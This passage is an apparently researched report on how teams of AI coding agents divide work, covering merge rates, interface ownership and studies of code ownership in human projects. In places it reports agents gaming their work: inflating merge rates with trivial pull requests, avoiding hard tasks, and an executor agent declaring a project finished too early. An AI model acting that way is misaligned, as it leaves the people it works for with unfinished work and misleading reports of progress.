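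The shared notes were evidently useful as well. In a smaller test, teams with a lead passed 31 of 50 tasks with a notepad and 15 of 46 without one. Messages had not helped the 2025 models in this way, but the two experiments differ in too many respects to say why.

Among the equal agents, 32 percent of pairs submitted two identical sets of changes, which can't conflict. CooperBench explains that both agents had fetched each other's code and ended up with one feature, losing the other. It also says that a conflict leaves only the first agent's changes, without the second feature. But a feature can't have been lost in every such case, because then only the 13 percent of pairs with different changes and a clean merge could have passed, and 51 percent did. Some agents must have put both features into one version, which takes fairly thorough coordination.

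Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Relic*, concluded that 183 of the benchmark's 652 tasks were flawed, mostly because the tests required something that the descriptions omitted or left unclear. One test, for example, accepts only the exact error message "Editing failed", which the description never mentions. Without the flawed tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 66 percent as a single agent, 59 percent as two equals and 74 percent with a lead, so the order stays the same. Du and colleagues were testing their own team system on the benchmark, which gave them an interest in the outcome, but they removed the same tasks for every arrangement.

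They also ran a small comparison with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models in the game project. On 47 tasks, a single agent passed 26 and two equal agents passed 13. The gap was still wide for this 2026 model, though it had nearly closed for GPT-5.5, another model from that year. Both models have since had successors, so these scores don't show how large the gap is today.

### What a merge rate adds

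A conflict count doesn't show whether an agent's work was merged into the program. An agent can avoid every conflict by never finishing anything. The merge rate shows this failure, as it did in the game project, where agents running older models abandoned many pull requests.

Du and colleagues describe a similar case in which, on one project, a team of eight agents with fixed roles accepted 168 individual changes but merged only two pull requests. A team using Relic, a system that turns the agents' own working rules into automatic checks, accepted 118 changes and merged 76 pull requests. Across ten projects and three models, teams with Relic merged 50 percent of their pull requests, compared with 44 percent for similar teams without its rules. Here the higher merge rate did go along with more working software, with 19.8 percent of the groups of related tests passing completely, compared with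 14.1 percent.

The same experiment shows that acceptance rates at an earlier stage can also mislead. Single agents had the highest share of individual changes accepted, at 86 percent, but the lowest share of test groups that passed completely, at 8.2 percent. Mediratta and colleagues also found changes that passed tests alone but failed once merged, so tests run before the merge can miss problems.

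An agent can raise its merge rate by making smaller pull requests. In Ogenrwot and Businge's data, about 10 percent of pull requests with around two changed lines conflicted, compared with almost 30 percent at 25 lines and 32 to 33 percent between roughly 50 and 200. Small pull requests are often good practice because reviewers can understand them more easily, but they also make the merge rate easy to inflate. If an agent opens nine pull requests that correct spelling and one that makes the invoice match the price page, and only the last one fails to merge, its merge rate is 90 percent even though the shop still overcharges customers.

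Merge rates also depend on reviewers. Some projects accept almost every pull request and others reject most of them, so differences in merge rate between projects may reflect the reviewers more than the agents. The next table gives an invented example of two projects in which some pull requests duplicate other work.

| | Lenient project | Strict project | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicates merged | 19 of 20 (95%) | 32 of 80 (40%) | 51 of 100 (51%) |
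| Others merged | 72 of 80 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 78 of 100 (78%) |

Within each project, reviewers merge duplicates more often than other pull requests, but duplicates seem to do much worse in the combined figures because most of them are in the strict project. Subramanian and colleagues found a similar reversal in their GitHub data. The odds of merging were 15 percent lower for pairs with nearly identical titles than for other pairs when they pooled all the repositories, but 51 percent higher when they compared pairs within the same repository.

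Finally, little of a merged pull request may remain in the final code. Projects merged every pull request in MergeGym's 1,252 conflicting pairs, so each would count as a success in a merge rate. Subramanian and colleagues examined how projects resolved 162 of these conflicts, and could trace 1,469 disputed passages in the final code. In half of those passages, the final text was exactly the later pull request's version. Combining the two versions would sometimes have been better, but the merge rate is the same whether a project combines two agents' work or replaces one agent's work with the other's.

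## Why do agents keep to separate files, and when is that right?

Agents often keep to separate files because people tell them to. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has an experimental feature that lets a lead agent start several teammates, assign them tasks and exchange messages with them. The feature's documentation, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, warns that two teammates who edit the same file will overwrite each other's work. It advises users to "Break the work so each teammate owns a different set of files."

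### Instructions and tools that separate agents

The advice makes sense for this feature because the teammates share one working copy of the project. If two of them save the same file, Git never compares their versions. Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* recommends worktrees instead for agents that a user runs separately. A worktree is an additional working copy of a repository in its own folder. Two agents in different worktrees can edit the same file without overwriting each other, but any conflict between their edits remains when somebody merges them. One Claude Code command splits a large change among 5 to 30 agents, each of which has its own worktree and opens its own pull request.

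Neither method settles an interface. In its documentation, Anthropic recommends teams for work that teammates can do independently. For work with many dependencies, it recommends a single session or subagents (helpers that report back to the agent that started them) instead. A user who follows the advice about files but ignores the advice about dependencies makes withdrawal more likely.

Researchers give agents similar instructions. CooperBench told its agents to prevent all merge conflicts, and *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) told a lead agent in some experiments to "never let two subagents write the same file". Anthropic's description of the prompts in its game experiment includes no such rule, so instructions are probably not the whole explanation.

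Larger teams have more reason to divide up the files. Cho and Lee (2026), in *AgentRoom*, give a formula for the chance that at least two of N agents choose the same file, if each chooses at random from K files:

chance of a collision = 1 − (1 − 1/K) × (1 − 2/K) × … × (1 − (N − 1)/K)

If two agents each choose one of five files at random, the chance that they choose the same one is 20 percent. With 1,000 files, the chance that at least two agents choose the same file is about 4 percent for ten agents and 96 percent for 80. Real agents don't choose at random, and Cho and Lee point out that a shared task makes them more likely to choose the same file. In the game project, for example, 18 agents each created a branch with the same name.

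Cho and Lee's AgentRoom lets agents reserve files. All the agents work in one shared folder, and software merges their simultaneous edits character by character. An agent is supposed to claim a file before writing to it, and the system refuses the claim if another agent holds the file, but it doesn't block the writing. In one case an agent corrected an error in a teammate's file, a fix that a strict lock would have prevented. The instructions also tell agents to read the existing files and use their teammates' code, so the agents have some guidance on how to connect the parts as well as keep them apart.

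Cho and Lee tested several arrangements on a financial ledger of at least 15 files. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and another copy of the model graded the results from 0 to 1.

| Arrangement | Average score | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents in separate folders, combined at the end | 0.456 | 12 |
| One agent | 0.544 | 32 |
| Two agents in a shared folder | 0.575 | 11 |
| The same, with instructions to cooperate | 0.588 | 7 |
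| The same, with tools for claims and messages | 0.669 | 14 |

Two agents in separate folders did worse than one agent, even though they had twice the computing budget. If both wrote a file with the same name, the script that combined their work kept the later version and silently dropped the other. Git would have reported a conflict, so the test makes separate folders look worse than they would in an ordinary project.

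The pairs with all the tools did best, but it isn't clear that the file claims were the reason. The same tools also let the agents message each other and see what their partner was doing, and the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Adding more agents didn't help. Teams of three averaged 0.553 and teams of four averaged 0.489.

### Cursor's browser project

Agents can also avoid each other without any rule about files. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, had a large team of agents build a web browser from scratch. Wilson Lin, who started the project, described it in two posts.

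*Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, by Lin, reports that Cursor's agents at first had equal status. Each agent read a shared file to see what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. To stop two agents from claiming the same task, Cursor required an agent to lock the file before changing it. But agents held locks for too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents got about as much done as two or three.

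Cursor then replaced the locks with a system in which agents could read the shared file at any time, but could write to it only if it had not changed since they last read it. This was more robust, but the agents still chose easy work. In his later post *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin writes that they "avoided contention and conflict" and preferred smaller, safer changes. No agent took responsibility for the difficult parts of the browser, and the project went for long periods without progress.

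This resembles what happened in the game project, except that Lin describes agents that avoided hard tasks and doesn't report how many agents edited each file.

Next, Cursor gave the agents different roles. A planner laid out the work, an executor assigned it to workers and was responsible for completing it, and a judge decided whether to start another round. This solved many of the problems, but each round took as long as its slowest worker. Cursor then dropped the planner and had the executor do the planning too. The executor now had so many duties that it sometimes stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself or declared the project finished too early.

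In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can give parts of the project to subplanners, which can divide their parts further. A worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the repository and doesn't communicate with other workers. When the worker finishes, the planner that requested the task receives a report on the work, including any concerns and any departures from the plan.

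These workers are more isolated than the agents in Anthropic's game project, which had a forum. But they don't need to know how the pieces fit together, because the planners are responsible for that. Measuring the workers' messages or shared files would make the team seem to avoid working together, whether or not the planners had settled the interfaces.

Cursor also removed its integrator, an agent that checked the quality of all the workers' changes and helped to combine them. With hundreds of workers, the integrator became a bottleneck, so Cursor let the workers resolve conflicts themselves. In CooperBench, by contrast, the lead agent improved results by combining two agents' work. It had only one assistant, so no queue could form.

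Finally, Cursor stopped requiring every change to be free of errors. Under the old rule, a single typo or altered interface could halt the whole system. Many agents abandoned their own tasks to fix the same error and got in each other's way. Cursor now accepts that agents sometimes edit the same file or rework the same code. Lin reports that the error rate stays "small and constant", and suggests having an agent regularly fix the remaining errors on a separate branch before a release.

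At its peak, the system made about 1,000 commits (saved sets of changes) per hour, and it ran for a week without human intervention. But these are the company's own accounts. Lin doesn't give a numerical error rate, say how many interfaces failed, or compare the team with a single agent on the same budget. Cursor also changed its instructions and models during the project, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the planners.

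### Possible causes in training

None of these sources isolates a cause in training, so the two explanations here are only guesses. Developers may train models mostly on tasks that an agent does alone, which would give the models little practice at working in code that someone else is changing. Training may also reward agents for changes that merge or pass their own tests, and keeping to separate files is an easy way to achieve both.

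Anthropic's comparison of five Claude models doesn't show which explanation is right, because the models differ in many ways at once. A better test would be to train two copies of the same model on the same team projects. One copy would earn a reward when its pull request merged, and the other when the combined program passed its tests. If only the first copy learned to stay in its own files, the reward would be the likely cause.

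### How human developers avoid merging

Programmers were avoiding each other's changes long before AI agents existed. De Souza, Redmiles and Dourish (2003) note in *"Breaking the code", moving between private and public work* that the tools that store a project's versions isolate developers from the effects of each other's work. A developer works in private and can choose when to make the result public by checking it in, which means adding it to the shared version.

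In 2002, de Souza spent eight weeks as an intern on a NASA software team and saw how its developers made that choice. The team had 25 developers and about a million lines of code. *Using Activity Theory to Understand Contradictions in Collaborative Software Development*, by de Souza and Redmiles, describes three habits.

Some developers hurried to check in their changes before their colleagues, because if a colleague checked in first, they had to repeat their tests to make sure the two changes worked together. "This is a race!" one of them said. Some check-ins introduced errors, but de Souza and Redmiles had no evidence that the hurry caused them.

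When many people were changing the same file, developers checked in unfinished work. This kept their own versions close enough to the shared one to merge without difficulty, but it also put the work into the shared version before the code review that the team's rules required.

Others waited until evening to check in changes that would force their colleagues to recompile the program, which could take 45 minutes. They did this to spare their colleagues the delay, not to avoid a merge.

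The NASA developers also told each other about upcoming changes. The rules required an email after each check-in, but developers sent it beforehand and added a description of how the change would affect others. Colleagues could then prepare for the change, ask about it or request a delay. A record of check-in times would show the racing and the waiting but not these conversations, and the history of an agent team's repository is incomplete in the same way.

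### The case for dividing up a program

Keeping developers apart can also be good design. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), David Parnas argued that each module, or separate part of a program, should hide a design decision that may later change. Other modules should be able to use it without knowing that decision.

Parnas compared two ways to divide up a small program that produces an alphabetical index. The more obvious way makes each step a module: one reads the lines, another rearranges them, another sorts them and so on. All of these modules depend on how the program stores the lines in memory, so a change to the storage format affects every one. In the other design, a single module stores the lines and the rest access them through its functions. A change to the format then affects only that module.

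The withdrawn shop resembles the first design. The price agent and the invoice agent have separate files, but both files contain a decision about rounding. Parnas's principle would put the rounding rule in a single function that both files call. The agents could then work separately, and a later change to the rule would reach both totals. *Sometimes You Need to See Through Walls* (de Souza, Redmiles and colleagues, 2004) quotes Parnas's description of a module as "a responsibility assignment rather than a subprogram". Someone has to be responsible for the rounding rule, whoever writes the files that call it.

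Melvin Conway observed in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that organisations tend to produce systems whose structure copies the way their members communicate. In his example, eight people had to write two compilers. Five of them worked on one, which ran in five phases, and three worked on the other, which ran in three.

Conway's law suggests that agents that never talk will write parts that connect only where someone planned it, if at all. It also suggests a remedy, which is to organise the team to match the program you want. If the price and the invoice depend on each other, one agent could write both, or two agents could share a planner.

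Researchers call this match between the links among people and the links in their work "mirroring". Colfer and Baldwin reviewed 142 studies of it in *The Mirroring Hypothesis* (2016). Most of the studies of companies and industries supported the hypothesis, but many open-source and similar projects were exceptions. Contributors to these projects often shared no employer or office but still wrote highly interdependent code, partly because everyone could see and change the shared design. Agents that share a repository can do the same if they read each other's code.

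Colfer and Baldwin also found that mirroring can become a trap, because a company whose teams closely match its current product may fail to notice when a new technology requires the parts to connect differently. The same could happen to a team of agents that divides up the files on the first day and keeps that division as the program grows.

De Souza and colleagues saw interfaces both help and hinder a human team. De Souza spent 11 weeks with a 57-person project at a large software company, where the server team wrote functions that the client team used. Before work began, both teams and the testers met to agree on each interface. The client team then received a dummy version of the functions so it could start coding while the server team wrote the real ones.

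This let the teams work separately for a while, but they still had to coordinate later. Interfaces changed after the meetings, and sometimes not everyone who used them found out. One developer called the result "a total moving target". The dummy functions also stopped being useful as the client code grew, because they had no real implementation. Integration had gone badly in the past, so the teams added a trial integration phase before the official one.

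The managers had also paired each developer who wrote an interface with one who used it. The pairs often didn't talk, because developers were afraid of bothering their counterparts, and some server developers didn't know who their counterpart was. An architect described people assuming that someone else was working on an interface, then finding "an empty void" when they needed it. These teams had agreed on their interfaces at the start, but nobody made sure that the agreements held.

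### Separate searches for security flaws

Anthropic's search for security flaws was a task with few dependencies. In that search, 45 Mythos Preview agents shared a forum, reviewed each other's findings, and found 266 flaws. Anthropic compared them with agents that worked independently, each on an assigned section of code. Those agents found 21.

The two results are not directly comparable. The independent agents used 6.5 million tokens, or about 310,000 per flaw, while the team used 27 million, or about 100,000 per flaw. The team therefore found nearly 13 times as many flaws in total, but only about 3 times as many per token. The team could also search anywhere, and about half of its flaws were outside the core directories to which Anthropic had restricted the independent agents. Within those directories, the two methods seemed to use about the same number of tokens per flaw.

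The team's advantage therefore seems to have come largely from its freedom to choose where to search. Communication may have helped with that choice, and Anthropic reports that the agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. But agents with the same freedom and no forum might also have done well, and Anthropic didn't test such a group. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, and the independent agents found nine that the team missed.

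### Separate modules in a larger program

Parallel agents have also built at least one large program whose parts depend on each other. Lyu and colleagues cite an industrial report in which 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler. It can build a working version of Linux, which requires many of its parts to work together. But compilers are unusually well suited to parallel work. C has a published standard, and the agents could compare their compiler with GCC, a widely used existing one. Much of how the parts had to fit together was therefore settled before the agents started.

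Lyu and colleagues studied when parallel agents are worth their cost. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which can start subagents that work in the same folder and report back. They compared a single agent that did everything with a main agent that could delegate work and decided for itself how to divide it. The tasks came from ProgramBench, the rebuilding tasks that Anthropic used for its system cards, and from NL2Repo, where agents build a Python library from a written description. The table shows the average share of hidden tests passed on 30 randomly chosen tasks from each.

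| Tasks and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | 3.8 times as much |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | 3.2 times as much |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | 3.1 times as much |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | 2.6 times as much |

The gains are small, and about half of the largest one comes from a single task. Two runs of the same arrangement on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so a result on any one task is weak evidence. At equal cost, the single agent did as well or better.

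How useful separate work appears depends partly on how a benchmark tests the program. NL2Repo's tests check each module by itself. After five minutes, the teams had passed 47 percent of them and the single agents 17 percent. ProgramBench tests the whole program, so no test can pass until some agent has written the code that connects the modules. On ProgramBench, the teams had no early lead, and their main agents wrote the connecting code later than single agents did. Tests of separate modules alone would make the team seem much further ahead than it was.

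Subagents helped more on ProgramBench's hard tasks, but partly because single agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol often stopped before they had checked their programs thoroughly, a problem that has little to do with teamwork. On 16 hard tasks, subagents raised the average score by 8.8 points. Without subagents, a short instruction to examine the original program first raised the single agent's score by 6.7 points, at much lower cost. GPT-6.1 Sol checked more without being told, and subagents added only 2.8 points.

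In longer runs, Lyu and colleagues found a possible advantage of dividing up the files. They asked a single agent and a team to each rebuild delta, a tool that displays the differences between versions of a file. The single agent put all 7,728 lines of its program in one file. The team, whose instructions forbade two subagents to write the same file, wrote 22 files, none with more than 12 percent of the code, and scored clearly higher even at equal cost. A single agent given the same instructions to divide the work closed at most a quarter of the gap after four hours. But each arrangement had only one long run on this task, so the result is closer to a case study than a general finding.

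A single agent can also write modular code. Across the three programs in the long runs, single agents on GPT-5.6 Sol typically used one file, while those on GPT-6.1 Sol used 21. The original programs typically had 99 files, so even the teams, with 20 to 26, divided their code much less finely than human developers had.

The clearest failure occurred when the agents rebuilt an interpreter for the programming language Lua. The main agent wrote the core and gave each of nine standard libraries to a separate subagent. Two of the libraries need access to the core's record of which functions are currently running, and no agent provided it. The single agent passed 76 tests that the team failed, and 69 of them depended on this access. The division had looked sensible because the libraries have different purposes and the agents could run the original interpreter to see how each library behaves.

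This is one of the clearest examples of withdrawal in the research so far. Lyu and colleagues describe the problem as an interface "that no agent owned". The team had a main agent in charge of the whole project, so appointing a leader wasn't enough to prevent the failure. This was a single run, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

### When separation works

Agents can safely keep to separate files if their parts depend little on each other, as in the search for security flaws. Otherwise, a person, a planner or one of the agents has to settle the interfaces before the agents rely on them, and remain responsible for them afterwards. A published standard or an existing program can settle much of an interface in advance, but it may leave out connections inside the new program, as the Lua example shows.

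The owner of an interface needs to know who uses it, tell them when it changes and check that the parts still work together, but doesn't need to write the code on both sides. The check has to use realistic examples. In one of Lyu and colleagues' long runs, the main agent of a team rebuilding a compiler added a rule that made the compiler reject any program with an import line. The agent then ran 27 checks and missed the problem, because every check used a one-line program.

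In the shop, if the tax rules changed, the owner of the shared rounding function would have to update it and compare the two totals again. In an 80-agent game, nobody can list every such connection between files on the first day. An agent that discovers a new one needs to know which agent or person to tell, and whoever is told needs the authority to change the files on both sides.

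## What does research on code ownership say about editing others' files?

An agent that has to change the code on both sides of an interface will often need to edit a file that another agent owns. In the best-known study of human teams, *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues found that the parts of Windows Vista and Windows 7 with one dominant owner tended to have fewer failures, while the parts with many minor contributors had more. This seems to be a reason to avoid such edits, and if agents are like Microsoft's developers, a team whose agents keep to their own files may be right to do so.

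Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. But the pattern is weaker evidence for keeping files separate than it seems, partly because of what the researchers measured and partly because of who the minor contributors were.

### Ownership in Windows

Bird and colleagues measured ownership of components. In Windows, a component is a compiled file, such as a program, a driver or a shared library, and developers usually build it from many source files. A developer's ownership of a component is the developer's share of all the changes to it. Anyone with at least 5 percent is a major contributor, and anyone with less is a minor contributor. Suppose four developers made 100 changes to a component:

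| Developer | Changes | Ownership | Contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70 | 70% | Major |
| Ben | 22 | 22% | Major |
| Chloe | 4 | 4% | Minor |
| Dan | 4 | 4% | Minor |

This component has two minor contributors, and its top owner made 70 percent of the changes. If Ben had also made Chloe's and Dan's changes, the top owner's share would still be 70 percent, but there would be no minor contributors. In one real Windows library, 17 engineers made 918 changes. The top owner made 41 percent of them, and 12 of the 17 engineers were minor contributors.

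For each component, the researchers counted failures before release and in the first six months afterwards, leaving out any that the development team didn't think important enough to fix. They calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1 and show how closely two rankings agree. In Vista, the number of minor contributors correlated at 0.86 with failures before release and 0.70 with failures afterwards. The top owner's share correlated at −0.49 with both. In Windows 7, the correlations with failures before release were 0.93 for minor contributors and −0.29 for the top owner's share. The correlations with failures after release were much weaker (0.25 and −0.02), probably because many components had no reported failures yet.

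A correlation like this can mislead. Bacchelli compares two Windows libraries in *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, a lecture that covers the study. One had 8 contributors, 4 of them minor. The other had 78 contributors, 74 of them minor, and eight times as many failures before release. But the second library was larger and had changed far more during development, and either difference could explain the failures.

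Bird and colleagues therefore built statistical models that also accounted for a component's size, complexity and churn (how much of its code had changed). The table shows how much of the variation in failures each model explained.

| Factors in the model | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size, complexity and churn | 26% | 29% | 24% | 18% |
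| These and the total number of contributors | 40% | 35% | 68% | 21% |
| These and the number of minor contributors | 46% | 41% | 70% | 21% |
| These and the numbers of minor and major contributors | 48% | 43% | 71% | 22% |
| All of the above and the top owner's share | 50% | 44% | 72% | 22% |

The number of minor contributors clearly improves the model, at least for failures before release. The top owner's share adds at most two percentage points of explanatory power once the other factors are included. So the study is good evidence that components with many minor contributors fail more often, but much weaker evidence that a component needs a dominant owner. The total number of contributors predicts failures nearly as well as the number of minor contributors, particularly in Windows 7, so the problem may be having many people work on a component, whatever their shares.

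### Why small contributors appear

Developers usually have a reason for editing other people's components. Bird and colleagues had seen that the owner of one component often needs to change another that it depends on, or that depends on it. In their example, a developer fixing media playback in Internet Explorer has to change the playback library, which somebody else owns. They predicted that a component's minor contributors would often be major contributors to components connected to it by a dependency. A student project that reused their measures, Software Archeology @ RIT's *Week 8 Status* (2015), summarises this as a finding of the study.

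These minor contributors changed someone else's code after finding that their own depended on it, which agents in a withdrawn team fail to do.

Their edits may still have caused failures, since they knew the component less well than its owner did. But a component that many others depend on will attract many small edits and have many ways to fail, even if every edit is correct. In the shop, for instance, the agents responsible for prices, invoices, refunds and tax reports might all adjust a shared rounding function, and a single fault in it would appear in all four places. The models in the table account for size, complexity and churn, but not for the number of dependencies, so they can't rule out this explanation.

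Bird and colleagues also found that their predictions of failures became much worse when they removed the minor contributors' changes from their data. *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015) describes this as showing that removing such contributions can improve the software. But Bird and colleagues removed the changes from a statistical model, not from Windows. Nobody has tested a version of Windows without those changes, and media playback might still have been broken in such a version.

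### Later studies

Greiler and colleagues, all at Microsoft, repeated the study on Office, Exchange, Office 365 and a later period of Windows development. They looked at source files and folders, which are much smaller than the components in the original study. A source file usually has only one or two contributors, so they raised the threshold for a major contributor from 5 to 50 percent.

Files with a lower top share had more bugs in all four products. The correlation between top share and bugs ranged from −0.25 to −0.48 for files, and from −0.46 to −0.68 for folders, using the average top share of the files inside. Files in which nobody had made half of the changes averaged about six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner.

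Bugs might also cause weak ownership, because more people may edit a faulty file to repair it. Greiler and colleagues therefore left bug fixes out when they calculated ownership, and they got similar results with the fixes included. However, a model that used only ownership measures missed more than 60 percent of the files with bugs.

Ownership metrics were less useful in open-source software. Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, studied seven projects in six programming languages, including Rails, jQuery and Jenkins. They read the changes by hand to identify bug fixes. In every project, modules with more minor contributors had more bug fixes, with correlations from 0.56 to 0.80. A larger share for the top owner went with fewer bug fixes, as expected, but the correlation was not statistically significant in two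 projects.

The number of minor contributors to a module closely tracked its total number of developers, with correlations of about 0.90 or higher. Between 50 and 79 percent of developers in the projects studied were minor contributors to every module they worked on, whereas few Windows developers were. In every project, the best predictor of bug fixes was either the module's length, the number of changes to it or its number of developers. The other ownership measures added little.

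Foucault and colleagues also separately counted the minor contributors who were major contributors elsewhere in the same project, like the developer who fixes media playback. This count predicted bug fixes less well than the ordinary ownership measures, or not at all. If small edits from the owners of other modules were especially harmful, we would expect the count to predict bug fixes better. However, some of the projects had only 16 to 30 modules, too few to reveal a modest effect.

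Security shows a similar pattern. Meneely and Williams (2009) compared the Red Hat Enterprise Linux 4 kernel's change history with its known vulnerabilities. According to Greiler and colleagues' summary, files that more than nine developers had changed were 16 times as likely to have a vulnerability. However, files with that many developers are also likely to be central ones that attackers and security researchers examine closely. Meneely, in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security*, points to miscommunication and a lack of team cohesion as ways that a growing team can introduce vulnerabilities, and keeping agents out of each other's files would not fix either problem.

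In all these studies, code with more contributors tends to have more faults, but the results differ on whether ownership adds anything to simpler measures. At Microsoft, a model based only on the number of edits did far worse than one based on ownership, while in the open-source projects the number of edits was often among the best predictors. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) had already shown that the relationship differed in strength between Windows Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the browser Firefox. None of the studies shows that faults would fall if developers stopped editing each other's code.

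### Files, components and lines

A team can have strong ownership of its files but weak ownership of its components. Suppose a game's combat system consists of ten files, and ten agents each write one, making the same number of changes. Each file has one owner, who made 100 percent of its changes. But if we treat the combat system as one component, as Bird and colleagues would, its top owner made only 10 percent of the changes.

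Anthropic found very high ownership of individual files, whereas the Windows study is about ownership of components. The study's results would count against the team in this example if the component had more authors. If 25 agents each wrote one of 25 files, each would own 4 percent of the combat system and be a minor contributor, even though none had edited another's file. The Windows results therefore don't support dividing one closely connected component among many agents. If anything, they favour giving the whole component to one agent or a few.

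High ownership of files is also common in successful human projects. In the Office releases that Greiler and colleagues studied, one person made all the changes to about three quarters of the files, even though Office discouraged strong ownership. An agent team with a similar share of single-editor files wouldn't be unusual, and its files might still fit together well.

Who counts as a minor contributor also depends on the threshold. Under the 5 percent rule, Ben's 22 percent makes him a major contributor to the example component. Under Greiler and colleagues' 50 percent rule, he is a minor one, and the component has three minor contributors instead of two.

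Researchers can also measure ownership by counting lines instead of changes. *Code Ownership* (Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn, 2024) compared the two methods because earlier studies had used both and little was known about how they differ. Bird and colleagues expected the choice to make little difference in Windows, where the numbers of changes and lines correlated above 0.9. But an agent may write a whole file in one change. If its teammates then make 20 one-line corrections, the agent has made one of 21 changes, or 4.8 percent, and counts as a minor contributor to a file it wrote almost entirely.

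Evidence about individual lines can seem to point the other way. Foucault and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Rahman and Devanbu that code involved in bugs was strongly associated with a single developer's contribution. Foucault and colleagues take this as support for sharing code, since nobody else had worked on those lines, but Bird and colleagues describe the same work as reporting findings similar to their own.

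### Shared ownership by design

Some teams deliberately let everyone edit everything. Extreme programming, a method that Kent Beck described in the 1990s, makes the whole team responsible for all the code, so any programmer may improve any part of it. Programmers don't have to wait for an owner who is busy or has left, and knowledge of the code spreads through the team. The method relies on frequent automated tests to catch a change that breaks someone else's work. Eric Raymond made a related argument for open-source software, that when enough people test and work on a program, they find almost every bug quickly and someone sees how to fix it.

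Greiler and colleagues, following Martin Nordberg, distinguish shared ownership, where everyone on a team may edit the code and responsibilities are clear, from having no owner, where several people change the code and nobody answers for its quality. The two are easily confused, and they can look identical in a repository's history because in both cases many people have changed the same file.

Greiler and colleagues interviewed Microsoft Office engineers about files with many contributors. The engineers already knew that some files had many contributors, for example because a team was handing over its work or restructuring the code, and these files didn't worry them. Other files surprised them because they hadn't known that different groups were changing the same code, and they wanted to find out why. When Office engineers change code outside their own area, an expert on that area learns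 of the change and approves it, often through code review.

There is little direct evidence that shared ownership produces better software. Under Office's approach, code with many contributors still tended to have more bugs. Of the projects Foucault and colleagues studied, Jenkins advocates shared ownership, while Mono makes whoever wrote a piece of code its owner and requires others to discuss changes with that person. In both projects, modules with a stronger top owner tended to have fewer bug fixes. The correlation was somewhat stronger in Jenkins (−0.54) than in Mono (−0.38), but two projects are too few to show which policy is better.

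Greiler and colleagues advise teams to understand the effects of strong ownership before enforcing it, because it stops knowledge from spreading. When nobody is clearly responsible for a file, they recommend naming an owner who knows about every change to it but doesn't have to be the only person allowed to change it. An agent team could adopt the same rule.

### Counting edits to others' files

The ownership studies count contributors, but they don't record what each contributor did. For agents, a more informative measure would start with cross-ownership edits, the changes that an agent makes to files that another agent owns:

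cross-ownership edit rate = the agent's changes to files that others own ÷ all of the agent's changes

We count each file in a merged pull request as one change, so an agent can't raise its rate by splitting an edit into many small commits. We also have to determine the owner just before each edit. Otherwise, an agent that replaces 150 of the 200 lines in a teammate's file becomes the file's owner, and its work no longer counts as editing someone else's code.

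The cross-ownership edit rate is more sensitive to small, important edits than Anthropic's code sharing score is. The invoice agent's one-line correction to the price file barely raised the code sharing score. If it was one of the agent's ten changes, the cross-ownership edit rate is 10 percent.

But the rate alone doesn't show whether the edits were useful, so each edit also needs to be classified. Suppose the invoice agent makes 20 changes, and four of them are to the price file, which contains 200 lines written by the price agent. The table shows each edit applied separately to the original file.

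| Edit to the price file | Class | Owner's lines that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Puts the rounding rule in a function that the invoice can call | Adaptation to a dependency | 197 of 200 |
| Prevents a crash when the basket is empty | Repair | 199 of 200 |
| Replaces tabs with spaces | Cosmetic change | 200 of 200, ignoring spacing |
| Replaces the discount rules with the invoice agent's own | Overwrite | 130 of 200 |

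The cross-ownership edit rate is 4 out of 20, or 20 percent. Only the adaptation is direct evidence that the agent dealt with a dependency. A team that only changed the spacing in each other's files could have the same rate.

Tests can help sort the edits. A cosmetic change leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. A repair fixes a fault in the owner's code itself, whereas an adaptation changes working code because another part needs something different from it. An overwrite removes working behaviour that the owner still needs. Tests seldom cover everything, so a person or another model will have to read some of the edits. Two readers should classify a sample independently to see how often they agree.

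The number of surviving lines is useful but can't replace this reading, because a good repair may rewrite an entire function and an overwrite may change a single line. For example, the invoice agent might switch the price file to its own rounding rule, so that the price page shows the wrong total even though 199 of the owner's 200 lines survive. Counting the lines again at the end of the project also helps. If the price agent has restored the old rule by then, the two agents disagreed about the interface and may not have settled it.

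Overwrites are worth counting separately because a merge rate includes them as successes. The classes would also help show whether Sonnet 5's agents in the game project mostly built on each other's code or overwrote it.

Developers on human teams commonly fix each other's defects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites several studies, all from before coding agents, in which developers fixed only about half of their own defects. But more repairs aren't always better, as Cursor found when many of its agents rushed to fix the same error.

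There is no ideal rate of cross-ownership edits. Agents may need hardly any if a planner has defined the interfaces well. A high rate can mean that agents are responding to each other's needs, or that the way the code is divided forces them to edit each other's files. Greiler and colleagues found that several teams sometimes had to edit the same files because of poor design or because a feature affected many parts of the program. If most of a team's cross-ownership edits are to one file, it may be better to redesign that file, as Parnas would have advised.

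### Review by a non-owner

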